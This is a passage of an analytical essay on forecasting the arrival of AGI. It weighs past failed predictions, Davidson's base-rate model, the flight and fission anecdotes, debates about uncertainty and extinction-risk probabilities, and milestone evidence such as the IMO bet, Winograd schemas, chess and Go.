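| Others | 13% | 50% |

In the sparse data available, AGI researchers predict earlier dates than other groups, but this doesn't show that they know more. People who think AGI is close are more likely to make a career of it, so these researchers may have been optimists before they became experts. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that this selection makes a group's median prediction about two decades too early. It guesses that a separate bias, from exciting predictions being more likely to be published, accounts for less than a decade. These guesses are about the best available estimates of how much later to move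 an optimist's date.

In his post *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) argues that the case against expert timelines still holds despite the mistake. Experts still disagree widely, and many past predictions were false. Psychologists have also found that expert judgment is best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and AGI forecasters have neither.

These are good reasons to distrust any one expert. If one says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. But AI Impacts points out that the middle of the group could still be close to the truth. The psychological findings also apply more to some forecasts than others. Armstrong and Sotala note that forecasters can do better by breaking the problem into parts, building models and making checkable shorter-term predictions, though surprisingly few of those in the collection had done so.

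### Why collections of failures lean early

Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proven wrong only by being too early. Someone who said in 1960 that AGI would take 200 years may have been far too pessimistic, but nobody can count that forecast as a failure yet. Experts do sometimes err in that direction, as Enrico Fermi did about nuclear fission. So we can't tell from a list of failed AGI predictions whether forecasters as a whole tend to predict it too early.

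The same problem undermines the comparison between the 15 failed predictions and the rest. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people said that AGI was 10, 20 and 30 years away. By 2005, the failures would be the 10-year predictions from 1980 and 1990 and the 20-year predictions from 1980. Their average wait is about 13 years, compared with 20 for all the predictions, even though people's habits never changed. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits than the full set. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two looked the same, so the more recent predictions probably differ from the older ones, which is the opposite of what they inferred.

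AI Impacts also compared old and new predictions, after cutting the collection from 95 to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and other unsuitable entries. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions from before and after 2000 give similar waiting times, but all six from before 1980 are shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so about 1.6% of the time. So the early public predictions were probably unusually optimistic. But the 1972 survey covered about ten times as many people and did not show the same optimism, which suggests that the optimists were the ones who published.

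The rest of the collection isn't a fair sample of expert opinion either. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions, or about 70%, came from three groups. Five were from the first AI scientists, 18 were from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 were from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created, and one of the futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI. Researchers with other contacts might have found quite different predictions.

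### Did the early critics have good reasons?

We could learn more about the present from these failures if someone had explained in advance why they would happen. The optimists' plans looked sensible at the time. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave AI its name. The workshop's organizers had long experience of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and they divided the project into sensible parts. Computers could already do calculations that only very able people could do, so nobody had a strong reason to think that understanding ordinary English would be much harder. The organizers mistakenly judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it seems to people.

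Some of their contemporaries had doubts. Claude Shannon, who had helped organize the workshop, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described job. When Minsky made optimistic bets at the same event, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait?" The librarian Mortimer Taube made a weaker argument. He claimed that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's ruled out machine intelligence, but never explained why it wouldn't also rule out intelligent brains.

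The most detailed critic was the philosopher Dreyfus (1965), whose RAND paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* described the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, with dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1960, for example, a chess program by Simon and two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The same year, the creator of a program that proved theorems in geometry wrote that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, which did not happen.

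Dreyfus also offered an explanation, arguing that people process information in three ways that step-by-step programs leave out. They stay dimly aware of things outside the focus of their attention, they separate what is essential in a situation from what is incidental, and they tolerate ambiguity without listing every possible meaning. In chess, a program has to search a rapidly growing number of possible moves, while a good player notices that one part of the board looks promising. If Dreyfus was right, success on easy problems was no sign that hard ones would soon be solved. Because this argument was about the technology, it could support a forecast of a long wait, which the optimists' poor record could not.

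Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons, as do Armstrong and colleagues. But Dreyfus also wrote that major progress in two of his four types of intelligent activity would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort". Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the time, but the quoted passage is hard to read that narrowly. Digital computers now play chess better than any human and translate well.

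Dreyfus's reasons mostly don't carry over to present systems. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrast two traditions in AI: one represents the world in symbols and manipulates them by logic, and the other simulates networks of neurons that learn. The 1965 paper criticized programs of the first kind, and today's leading systems are neural networks. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks outperformed people in all the areas Dreyfus discussed except problem solving, and AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. A skeptic today can still argue as Dreyfus did, but would have to name something that present methods can't do and explain why improving them won't help.

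### What seventy years without AGI show

Apart from anything forecasters have said, we know that people have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and haven't succeeded. This is evidence for a longer wait, since failure so far is more likely if AGI is hard. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, calculates how strong this evidence is. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort people put into AI and that nobody has built AGI.

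In the simplest version of his model, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose that in 1956 this person gave the first year a chance of 1 in N. Each failure makes it more likely that the unknown chance is small, so after n years without AGI the chance for the next year falls to 1 in N + n. To get the chance for a longer period, we multiply together the chances of failing in each year and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

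chance of AGI in the next k years = k / (N + n + k − 1)

If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 100, the chance of success within the first ten years is 10/109, or about 9%. After seventy years of failure, the chance of success within the next ten is 10/179, or about 6%. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points.

| First-year chance | Chance for the next ten years, in 1956 | Chance for the next ten years, in 2026 |
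|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure are strong evidence against the view that AGI would arrive almost at once, but they hardly affect the view that it would take centuries. So the failures alone can't justify giving AGI a 1% chance in the next ten years. In this model, anyone who gives that estimate must also have thought in 1956 that AGI was extremely hard.

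Davidson prefers a first-year probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He bases this partly on 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years, and partly on how rarely inventions transform work and society. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

The model also helps explain why AGI can seem to stay the same distance away. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the median wait is 99 years in 1956 and 169 years in 2026. A forecaster who learned only that AGI hadn't arrived should keep moving the predicted date later. Similar waiting times in old and new predictions are therefore only weak evidence that people were ignoring the facts, as AI Impacts also observes.

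The calculation above assumes the person was moderately confident in the original estimate of 1 in 100. The estimate should fall less after each failure if it rested on strong grounds, such as the results of many closely similar projects, and more if the person thought AGI would turn out to be either very easy or almost impossible.

The starting year matters because it sets the number of failures. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. If the first-year chance is still 1 in 100, this gives about 7% for the next ten years, compared with 6% when starting in 1956. Starting in 1650, when philosophers were trying to express reasoning in symbols, gives about 2%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, gives 0.1%. But there was far less technological progress in an ancient year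 than in a modern one. When Davidson gives ancient years less weight, everything before 1956 amounts to between 139 and 220 trials, and the chance for the next ten years rises to about 3%.

What counts as a trial can matter more. If research causes progress, it makes sense to count growth in research rather than years. One of Davidson's alternatives treats each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research as a trial. AI research has grown faster than research in general, so each year contains more trials than it would in a typical field. Another alternative counts each 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. In his more aggressive scenario, training the largest system takes about two million times as much computation in 2036 as in 2020. Those 16 years would then contain more than a third as many trials as the previous 64, compared with a quarter if we count calendar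 years.

Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made with information up to 2020, were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computation. The computation estimate is higher partly because he gave more weight to a late starting date. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's model, objects that the idea of a "first trial" of AGI makes no sense, let alone giving it a probability. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of independent attempts. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these gave yearly chances of AGI within a factor of two of those from his original model. The choice of first-year chance makes a much bigger difference, and it remains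 largely a matter of judgment.

More seriously, the model leaves out all evidence of how close AI has come to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the model's near-term probabilities of AGI too high, because the best systems then were far less capable than AGI. AI systems have improved enormously since, as the growth in their time horizons shows, and the model leaves that out too. Its results are a starting point for someone who hasn't yet looked at AI's progress.

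### When an old failure counts against a new forecast

A failed forecast is a reason to doubt a new one if whatever made it fail is likely to affect the new one too. Both might use the same method, come from the same kind of forecaster, or depend on the same mistaken assumption.

In the earlier example, a forecaster of uncertain reliability announced that AGI would arrive within five years, and the listener raised their probability of that from 20% to 33%. Suppose the same forecaster had made a similar announcement years ago and been wrong. An unreliable forecaster was six times as likely as a reliable one to make that false announcement, so the listener should now rise only to about 23%. If someone else made the failed forecast and had nothing relevant in common with this forecaster, the listener should still rise to 33%. If there is an even chance that the failure bears on this forecaster's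 reliability, the listener should rise to about 27%.

All three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992 extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where machines would match estimates of the brain's. Armstrong and Sotala object that this method works only if AGI needs no new ideas, and that many such forecasters never argue for that assumption. The objection applies equally to anyone who uses the method today. It has much less force against a forecast that extrapolates a trend in the tasks AI can complete, because those results already reflect any new ideas researchers have had.

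An individual forecaster's track record can also be informative. In 1999 Kurzweil published many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them. About 42% of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true", which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive for such specific claims made ten years ahead. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned were much more favorable, and one counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his trend models deserve more trust than his personal judgment, which is useful for judging his later forecasts but is little evidence about other people's.

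Many of the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence. This early assumption failed the most clearly, because computers went on to beat every human player without coming close to AGI.

Kokotajlo's estimate of when AI will automate coding may contain this kind of error in one place. He assumes that AI able to make programmers twenty times as fast could replace them altogether. Like the early researchers, he is inferring a broader ability from a narrower one, and the history of chess is a good reason to ask for evidence that the inference holds. Simon's failure is hardly a reason to doubt Kokotajlo's figures for how much AI already speeds up programmers, because Simon had no comparable figures.

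## What follows if AI progress is hard to predict

Many people have concluded from seventy years of failed forecasts that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. Some of them say there is no reason to worry yet, because nobody has shown that AGI is near, while others say it may come soon, because nobody has ruled that out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for the second conclusion in his 2017 essay, partly because the experts he questioned could hardly name anything that AI would still be unable to do in two years. MIRI, the institute he co-founded, makes a similar argument in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* People can be right that a technology is coming and still have no idea when it will arrive. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first saw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have known that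 the first bomb would be ready in six years.

### What uncertainty does to a forecast

Suppose Emma is sure that AGI will arrive between 2050 and 2069, and Frank is sure that it will arrive between 2027 and 2031. Each thinks every year in their own range is equally likely. Both then learn that AI is much harder to predict than they had thought, so they widen their ranges.

| Forecaster | Old range | Chance of AGI before 2035 | New range | Chance of AGI before 2035 |
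|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 2050–2069 | 0% | 2030–2089 | 8% |
| Frank | 2027–2031 | 100% | 2027–2046 | 40% |

If AI progress is hard to predict, Emma and Frank should both widen their ranges. This makes Emma, who expects AGI to be distant, give more weight to early arrival. It makes Frank, who expects AGI soon, give early arrival less weight, since he can only widen his range toward later years because the earlier ones have already passed. "It may be soon" is therefore a good reply to someone who is confident that AGI is distant, and "nobody knows" is a good reply to someone who is confident that it's close. But Emma and Frank still disagree, and the difficulty of prediction gives neither of them a reason to adopt the other's range.

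We can't derive a date from complete ignorance either. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), recommends giving a statement a probability of 50% if you know nothing about it. Someone who applied this rule to both "AGI arrives by 2030" and "AGI arrives by 2050" would be assigning zero probability to AGI arriving between those dates.

To choose the middle of a forecast, we need either a base rate (how often something happened in comparable past cases) or a mechanism (an account of what drives progress and how much remains). Tom Davidson's calculation based on seventy years of AI research uses a base rate, and Daniel Kokotajlo's calculation based on the speed of programmers uses a mechanism.

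A base rate is only as reliable as the comparison behind it. In October 1903, 69 days before the Wright brothers flew, a *New York Times* editorial estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to build a flying machine. The estimate relied on a comparison with the evolution of birds, assuming that nature needed a thousand years to make a bird with rudimentary wings fly easily.

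### Always twenty years away

A common joke about AGI is that it's always twenty years away. This could be exactly what a correct forecaster would say. Imagine that someone rolls a twenty-sided die once a year, and AGI arrives the first time it lands on 1. Call the expected wait, in years, W. The first roll takes one year, and 19 times out of 20 the wait then starts again from the beginning:

W = 1 + (19/20) × W, so W = 20

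Earlier rolls have no effect on later ones, so even after fifty years of failure, the expected wait is still twenty years. A forecaster who understands the die should predict a twenty-year wait every year, including the year before AGI arrives.

The chance that AGI arrives within k years is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

| Years from now | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
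| 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 87% |

If the chance of arrival is the same each year until it happens, an expected wait of twenty years means a 23% chance of arrival within five. The next year is the most likely year of arrival, and the median wait is only about 14 years, because a few very long waits pull up the average.

This model assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly chance and never sees any progress. If the chance is unknown, each year without AGI is a reason to lower one's estimate of it, as in Davidson's model, and so to expect a longer wait. Forecasters can also observe research progress, which can shorten the expected wait. Suppose that AGI requires four discoveries in a fixed order, and that researchers have a 1 in 5 chance each year of making the next one. The expected wait is again twenty years at the start, but the chance of AGI within five years is only 0.7%. After three discoveries,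 the expected wait is five years and the chance of AGI within five years is 67%, so a forecaster who saw all three and still said "twenty years" would be making a mistake.

AI research falls somewhere between these models. Yudkowsky expected that after each breakthrough nobody would know how many more were needed, which would leave forecasters about as uncertain as before. But according to MIRI's page, the median Metaculus forecast for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, which cut the expected wait from 28 years to ten. These forecasters may have read too much into the progress they saw, and a change that large suggests the 2021 date deserved little trust. Still, they clearly thought they were seeing signs that AGI was getting closer, and whether those signs justified the change depends on the bridge premise connecting them to AGI.

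### The stories of flight and fission

In Yudkowsky's essay, Wilbur Wright's gloomy prediction about powered flight is fifty years, but on MIRI's later page it is a thousand.

The fifty-year figure comes from Wilbur Wright himself. *Great Aviation Quotes* reproduces a speech he gave in Paris in November 1908, in which he said he had told his brother Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another of his recollections, in which he predicted that flight "would not be within our lifetime". The thousand-year figure comes from Orville's memory of the remark, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission prints beside the "lifetime" version. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so fifty years and a lifetime are roughly the same prediction, and his own versions deserve more trust than his brother's. But all three are recollections, and the mistake made a good story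 by 1908, which may have affected how it was told.

Wright also made the remark at a low point. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced far less lift than they had calculated, and they considered their experiments a failure. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested more than two hundred wing shapes, and by Christmas they had found serious errors in the published figures they had relied on. Wright therefore had much better evidence within a few months of his forecast. An inventor can evidently be badly wrong two years ahead, but we can't tell whether Wright would have said the same thing a year before the first flight.

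Enrico Fermi's 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible also looks different in context. MIRI's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* describes how Szilard took his idea to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who asked Fermi about it. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and that by "remote" he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

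Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, points out that Fermi's 10% forecast for a nuclear chain reaction may have been reasonable, since things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Nobody could tell without seeing many more of his forecasts. A commenter on Aird's post replies that Fermi still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, which shows how little even the best-informed people knew. Both points are sound. Fermi's number may have been right given what he knew, but he lacked the most important piece of information.

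Fermi had a strong sign that a nuclear chain reaction was possible more than three years before he produced one. According to *Leo Szilard*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, Fermi and Szilard ran separate experiments at Columbia University in March 1939, and both found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. A team in France found the same. Szilard later wrote that he had very little doubt that night that the world was headed for grief. Most of the public learned about nuclear weapons from the news of Hiroshima. The case is therefore better evidence that outsiders can miss a coming technology than that insiders can.

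Yudkowsky also cites Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The philosopher Toby Ord tells the same story in *The Precipice* and says Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. Aird notes that Rutherford's dismissal helped prompt Szilard's idea, and that Rutherford may have been hiding his real opinion. If he was, the remark is poor evidence of how well experts forecast when they are trying to be accurate. But a commenter objected that technology looks even harder to predict if a forecast can help cause its own failure, and Aird largely accepted this.

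### How much a few cases prove

Aird's more important objection is that these cases aren't a fair sample. Ord, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all draw on the same small set, probably because they or someone they read went looking for experts' mistakes. Aird argues that such a search would be almost as likely to find four cases if experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

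Suppose experts have confidently called a technology impossible or distant on 1,000 occasions. They made ten mistakes if they were wrong 1% of the time, and 990 if they were wrong 99% of the time. A determined searcher will find four mistakes in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But if four forecasts picked at random were all wrong, that would be overwhelming evidence for the higher error rate. The chance of that result is about 96% if experts are wrong 99% of the time, and about one in 100 million if they're wrong 1% of the time.

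Kokotajlo answered in a comment that even hand-picked cases are informative if there were few to pick from. If history contains only about 100 technologies as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of important technologies did. This is a fair way to get a minimum, though 2% is low. He also suggested a less biased sample, a set of technological advances that AI Impacts had chosen because they broke with past trends, not because they had surprised experts.

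In the end Aird agrees with Ord's main claim. Ord writes, in a passage Aird quotes, that denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be skeptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it". The flight and fission cases are enough to refute the belief that experts are almost certainly right when they call a technology distant.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander's essay describes what he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. He writes that people reasoned about AI timelines this way for years, concluding that AGI wouldn't arrive soon because they didn't know when it would arrive. But he mainly criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen, and their dispute is about whether AI will destroy humanity, not when it will reach some level of ability.

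In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observes that nobody foresaw the long-run effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and argues that nobody can foresee those of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He also thinks that people who argue about the future at length talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than the many ways a changed world could still function.

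Cowen still thinks people should address the risks. He supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and has funded some of it. He also has reasons besides uncertainty for going ahead with AI. He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so staying put isn't an option, and that AI offers great benefits, including help with other threats to humanity. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thinks the people who fear extinction need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power.

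Alexander says he has trouble finding a strong version of the argument, and he answers three possible ones:

- Major inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is about zero. Alexander replies that one could just as well count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human ancestor and replaced it, which gives a base rate of about 100%.
- Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could make it safe by thinking up 99 harmless reasons for its visit, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely.
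- Nobody has proved that AI will cause extinction, so we should treat the chance as zero. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

These replies are effective against anyone who concludes that AI is safe because we don't know what it will do. They don't answer Cowen's argument that the world is about to change whatever we do about AI, which Alexander's essay doesn't discuss. But Cowen also expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is a long-range forecast that a radical agnostic would need some special reason to make.

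The second and third of Alexander's replies apply to arrival dates. If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in each of the next twenty years, each year is unlikely, but together they have a 60% chance. A lack of proof that AGI is near also doesn't make the chance of early arrival zero. The dispute over base rates also applies, since people can choose different starting years and comparisons for AGI, though the history of AI research narrows the choice. Cowen's point about pessimism concerns AI's effects on the world, so it has no bearing on dates. He also accepts that people can predict the short-term effects of new technology, though imperfectly, so his agnosticism is not an argument that AGI is distant.

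### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no good set of past cases to base estimates on and no tested theory like those physicists use for purely physical systems. They therefore consider published probabilities of extinction mostly speculation that looks more rigorous because it is written as numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evidence of a threat to humanity's existence may come too late to be useful, but add that governments still have to set priorities. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

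They also claim that policies restricting AI are likely to increase the danger. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, this claim needs evidence, just as an estimate of the risk does.

Their objection is weaker against forecasts of AI capabilities. Estimates of extinction risk are often 1% or less, and it would take hundreds of resolved forecasts to tell whether events given a 1% chance happen one time in a hundred or one in a thousand. Forecasts of capabilities often involve much larger probabilities and nearer milestones, so a few years of results can show that a method works badly. Capability forecasters can also work from measured trends.

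But nobody has yet been scored on predicting AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on short-term, precise questions, such as whether AI will score above 90% on a certain test by a certain year, but poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still applies to the step from milestones to AGI, where forecasters have to rely mostly on their own judgment.

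### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out whether people can predict technology decades ahead by checking how old forecasts turned out, but he found it hard to learn much of value from the studies he gathered. For Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which covers forecasts of ten years or more, he looked for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts and commissioned a new one with a target of at least 400 forecasts.

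Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check.

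Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that about 232 million people in the United States would be aged 14 or over in 2000. The researchers checking it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident, but badly overconfident if they were 90% confident. The difficulty of the questions matters too, and most of the studies didn't compare the forecasters with a simple method, such as extending the past trend in a straight line. Even the best-known forecasting projects seem never to have checked their results, which gave the forecasters little reason to be careful.

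The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems in a long study of political and economic forecasts by asking precise questions with fixed answers. People often cite the study as proof that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. Muehlhauser found that accuracy did fall toward chance over that period, but less than the claim had led him to expect. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published in 2005, and none of the 25-year ones had. The questions covered topics such as elections and military spending, which may be easier or harder to predict than AI.

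The historical record shows neither that long-range forecasting works nor that it's impossible. Muehlhauser notes that people on each side usually just list the old forecasts that suit them. His findings are a strong reason for forecasters to state their targets and probabilities precisely now, so that someone can score their forecasts later.

### Preparing for an uncertain date

A forecast can be useful without being precise. In the earlier example, the government could prepare for AGI at a cost of 10, and would lose 100 if AGI arrived when it was unprepared. It should therefore prepare if the chance of AGI within five years is above 10%. An estimate as wide as 15% to 60% would be enough to justify preparing. So would the 23% chance in the die example, even though the expected wait is twenty years. A range of 5% to 30% would leave the decision open, which would give the government a reason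 to pay for better forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11 without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle without preparation. Sarma and colleagues add that plans for difficult scenarios are often useful in easier ones.

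When AI progress is hard to predict, planners also have reason to choose in advance what evidence would change their plans. For example, a government that assumes a long wait should reconsider if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI does more than half of AI research. Governments can wait for measured changes in employment before helping workers, but they should base security measures on what AI systems can do, such as whether they give attackers an advantage over defenders.

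Waiting for such signs is risky if AGI comes early. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, have put AGI only one to four years away. On that schedule, many of the measures Sarma and colleagues recommend would come too late, so they argue for starting now to prepare for several scenarios.

Preparing for several scenarios still requires some forecasting, because planners have to decide which ones are plausible enough to include. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. Someone who rejected every AI forecast as worthless would have no grounds for treating AGI arriving by 2030 differently from an alien invasion.

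## What reaching or missing a milestone shows

Many arguments about AI timelines name a checkable achievement, give a date for it or report whether AI can do it yet, and rely on a bridge premise that connects it to the date of the target capability. For example, a government that plans to rethink its assumptions once AI can complete several weeks of software work on its own treats that achievement as a sign of how close AGI is.

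A bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky has all three parts. In November 2021 they disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, added the bridge premise that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

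That change would double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Christiano must therefore have thought a gold medal about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. He expected a miss, so a miss should have lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2040 only slightly, from 25% to about 24%.

### How each part can fail

A precisely defined milestone can still measure the wrong thing. The score needed for an Olympiad gold depends on how well the human contestants do, and people and machines find different problems hard. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, which he usually took to be the sixth. A commenter replied that a program with the right tool can prove in one line some inequalities that most contestants fail to prove.

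A milestone's deadline can be ambiguous too. At one point Yudkowsky spoke of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. If a company had finished a capable system in October 2025, both could have claimed to have won. Christiano had to explain his intended reading on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet.

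The bridge premise is the hardest part to check. It fails if AI can reach the milestone by a method that is useless for anything else, as happened with chess, or if the target capability needs many other things that the milestone doesn't test. Yudkowsky pointed out that we would need to watch a thousand Earths to learn how reliably a given milestone comes before AGI, but we have only one.

### The least impressive feat

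The AI researchers Yudkowsky questioned before his 2017 essay mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. They named a robot that puts away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and good performance on Winograd schemas.

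A Winograd schema tests whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. AI systems were then getting 50% to 60% of such questions right, where guessing would get 50%. The panelist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years, whatever techniques people used. Within a few months, a new method reached about 70%. The prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote about it, with a year left.

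This was a much more informative answer than "decades away", because it could soon have turned out wrong. Suppose the panelist was 95% sure that AI would stay below 80%, and a more optimistic colleague was only 70% sure. Staying below 80% would favor the panelist by a ratio of about 1.4, and passing it would favor the colleague by a ratio of 6. Someone who says only that AGI is decades away gives no probability for anything in the next two years, so no result in that time can count for or against that view.

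Yudkowsky asked for the *least* impressive feat that AI wouldn't achieve, which meant asking where each panelist thought the limit lay. That is where forecasters are most likely to disagree. Nobody learns anything when AI fails to do something spectacular that everyone expected it not to do by next year. But neither answer came with a bridge premise, so the results would have shown how well the panelists understood AI progress without showing much about when AGI would arrive.

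Someone can know that a thing will be impossible in ten years without knowing what will be impossible in two, though Yudkowsky argued that anyone who can do the first should find the second easy. An engineer can be sure that no transistor will ever be smaller than an atom without knowing how small next year's transistors will be. Likewise, someone might think that AI can't match the best medical researchers without data from trials that take a decade, and have no idea which tests AI will pass next year. Asked what AI won't be able to do in two years, they could only name something close to AGI itself. But this objection to Yudkowsky's argument works only for people who can say what the distant limit is and why it will hold.

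### Why the first successes mislead

When AI first does something impressive, the task was probably easier than people thought. Yudkowsky gave this as a partial defense of those who say, after every success, that the task didn't need real intelligence. People are uncertain how hard each task is for a machine, so the tasks AI manages first will tend to be those whose difficulty they most overestimated.

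Suppose researchers believe that ten tasks each need an ability of 100 on some scale. The true requirements average 100 but range from 40 to 160. An AI system with an ability of 50 manages only the task that needs 40. Anyone who still believes this task needs 100 will think the system is at least twice as capable as it is. The nine remaining tasks need about 107 on average, slightly more than the researchers believe.

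The effect is strongest when people call something a milestone only after AI has done it. It is weaker when they choose a single task in advance, and it nearly disappears when AI completes most of a list fixed beforehand. If the system in the example had completed eight of the ten tasks, nobody could explain the result by saying those eight happened to be easy.

### Chess and Go

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It won by searching enormous numbers of moves and judging the resulting positions by rules its makers had tuned for chess. Yudkowsky concluded that the match mostly showed that a machine can play chess without techniques that work elsewhere. Faster computers would probably have beaten Kasparov at about the same time whether AGI was twenty years away or two hundred, so the likelihood ratio between those two timelines is close to 1.

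AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol was stronger evidence. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, also searched through possible moves, but it used neural networks that had learned from examples and practice which moves were promising. Researchers were already using such networks to recognize images and translate text. Yudkowsky concluded that existing techniques would go further toward general ability than he had expected. He also concluded that the human brain's way of learning was easier to match than he had thought, because he would have expected it to give people an advantage at Go.

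He didn't think AlphaGo's method would lead to AGI by itself, and the first version still relied on some hand-picked features of Go. But the method was general enough that its success was more likely if AI would soon learn many other things. Someone who didn't know how either program worked would have had no reason to treat the two victories differently.

### Olympiad gold

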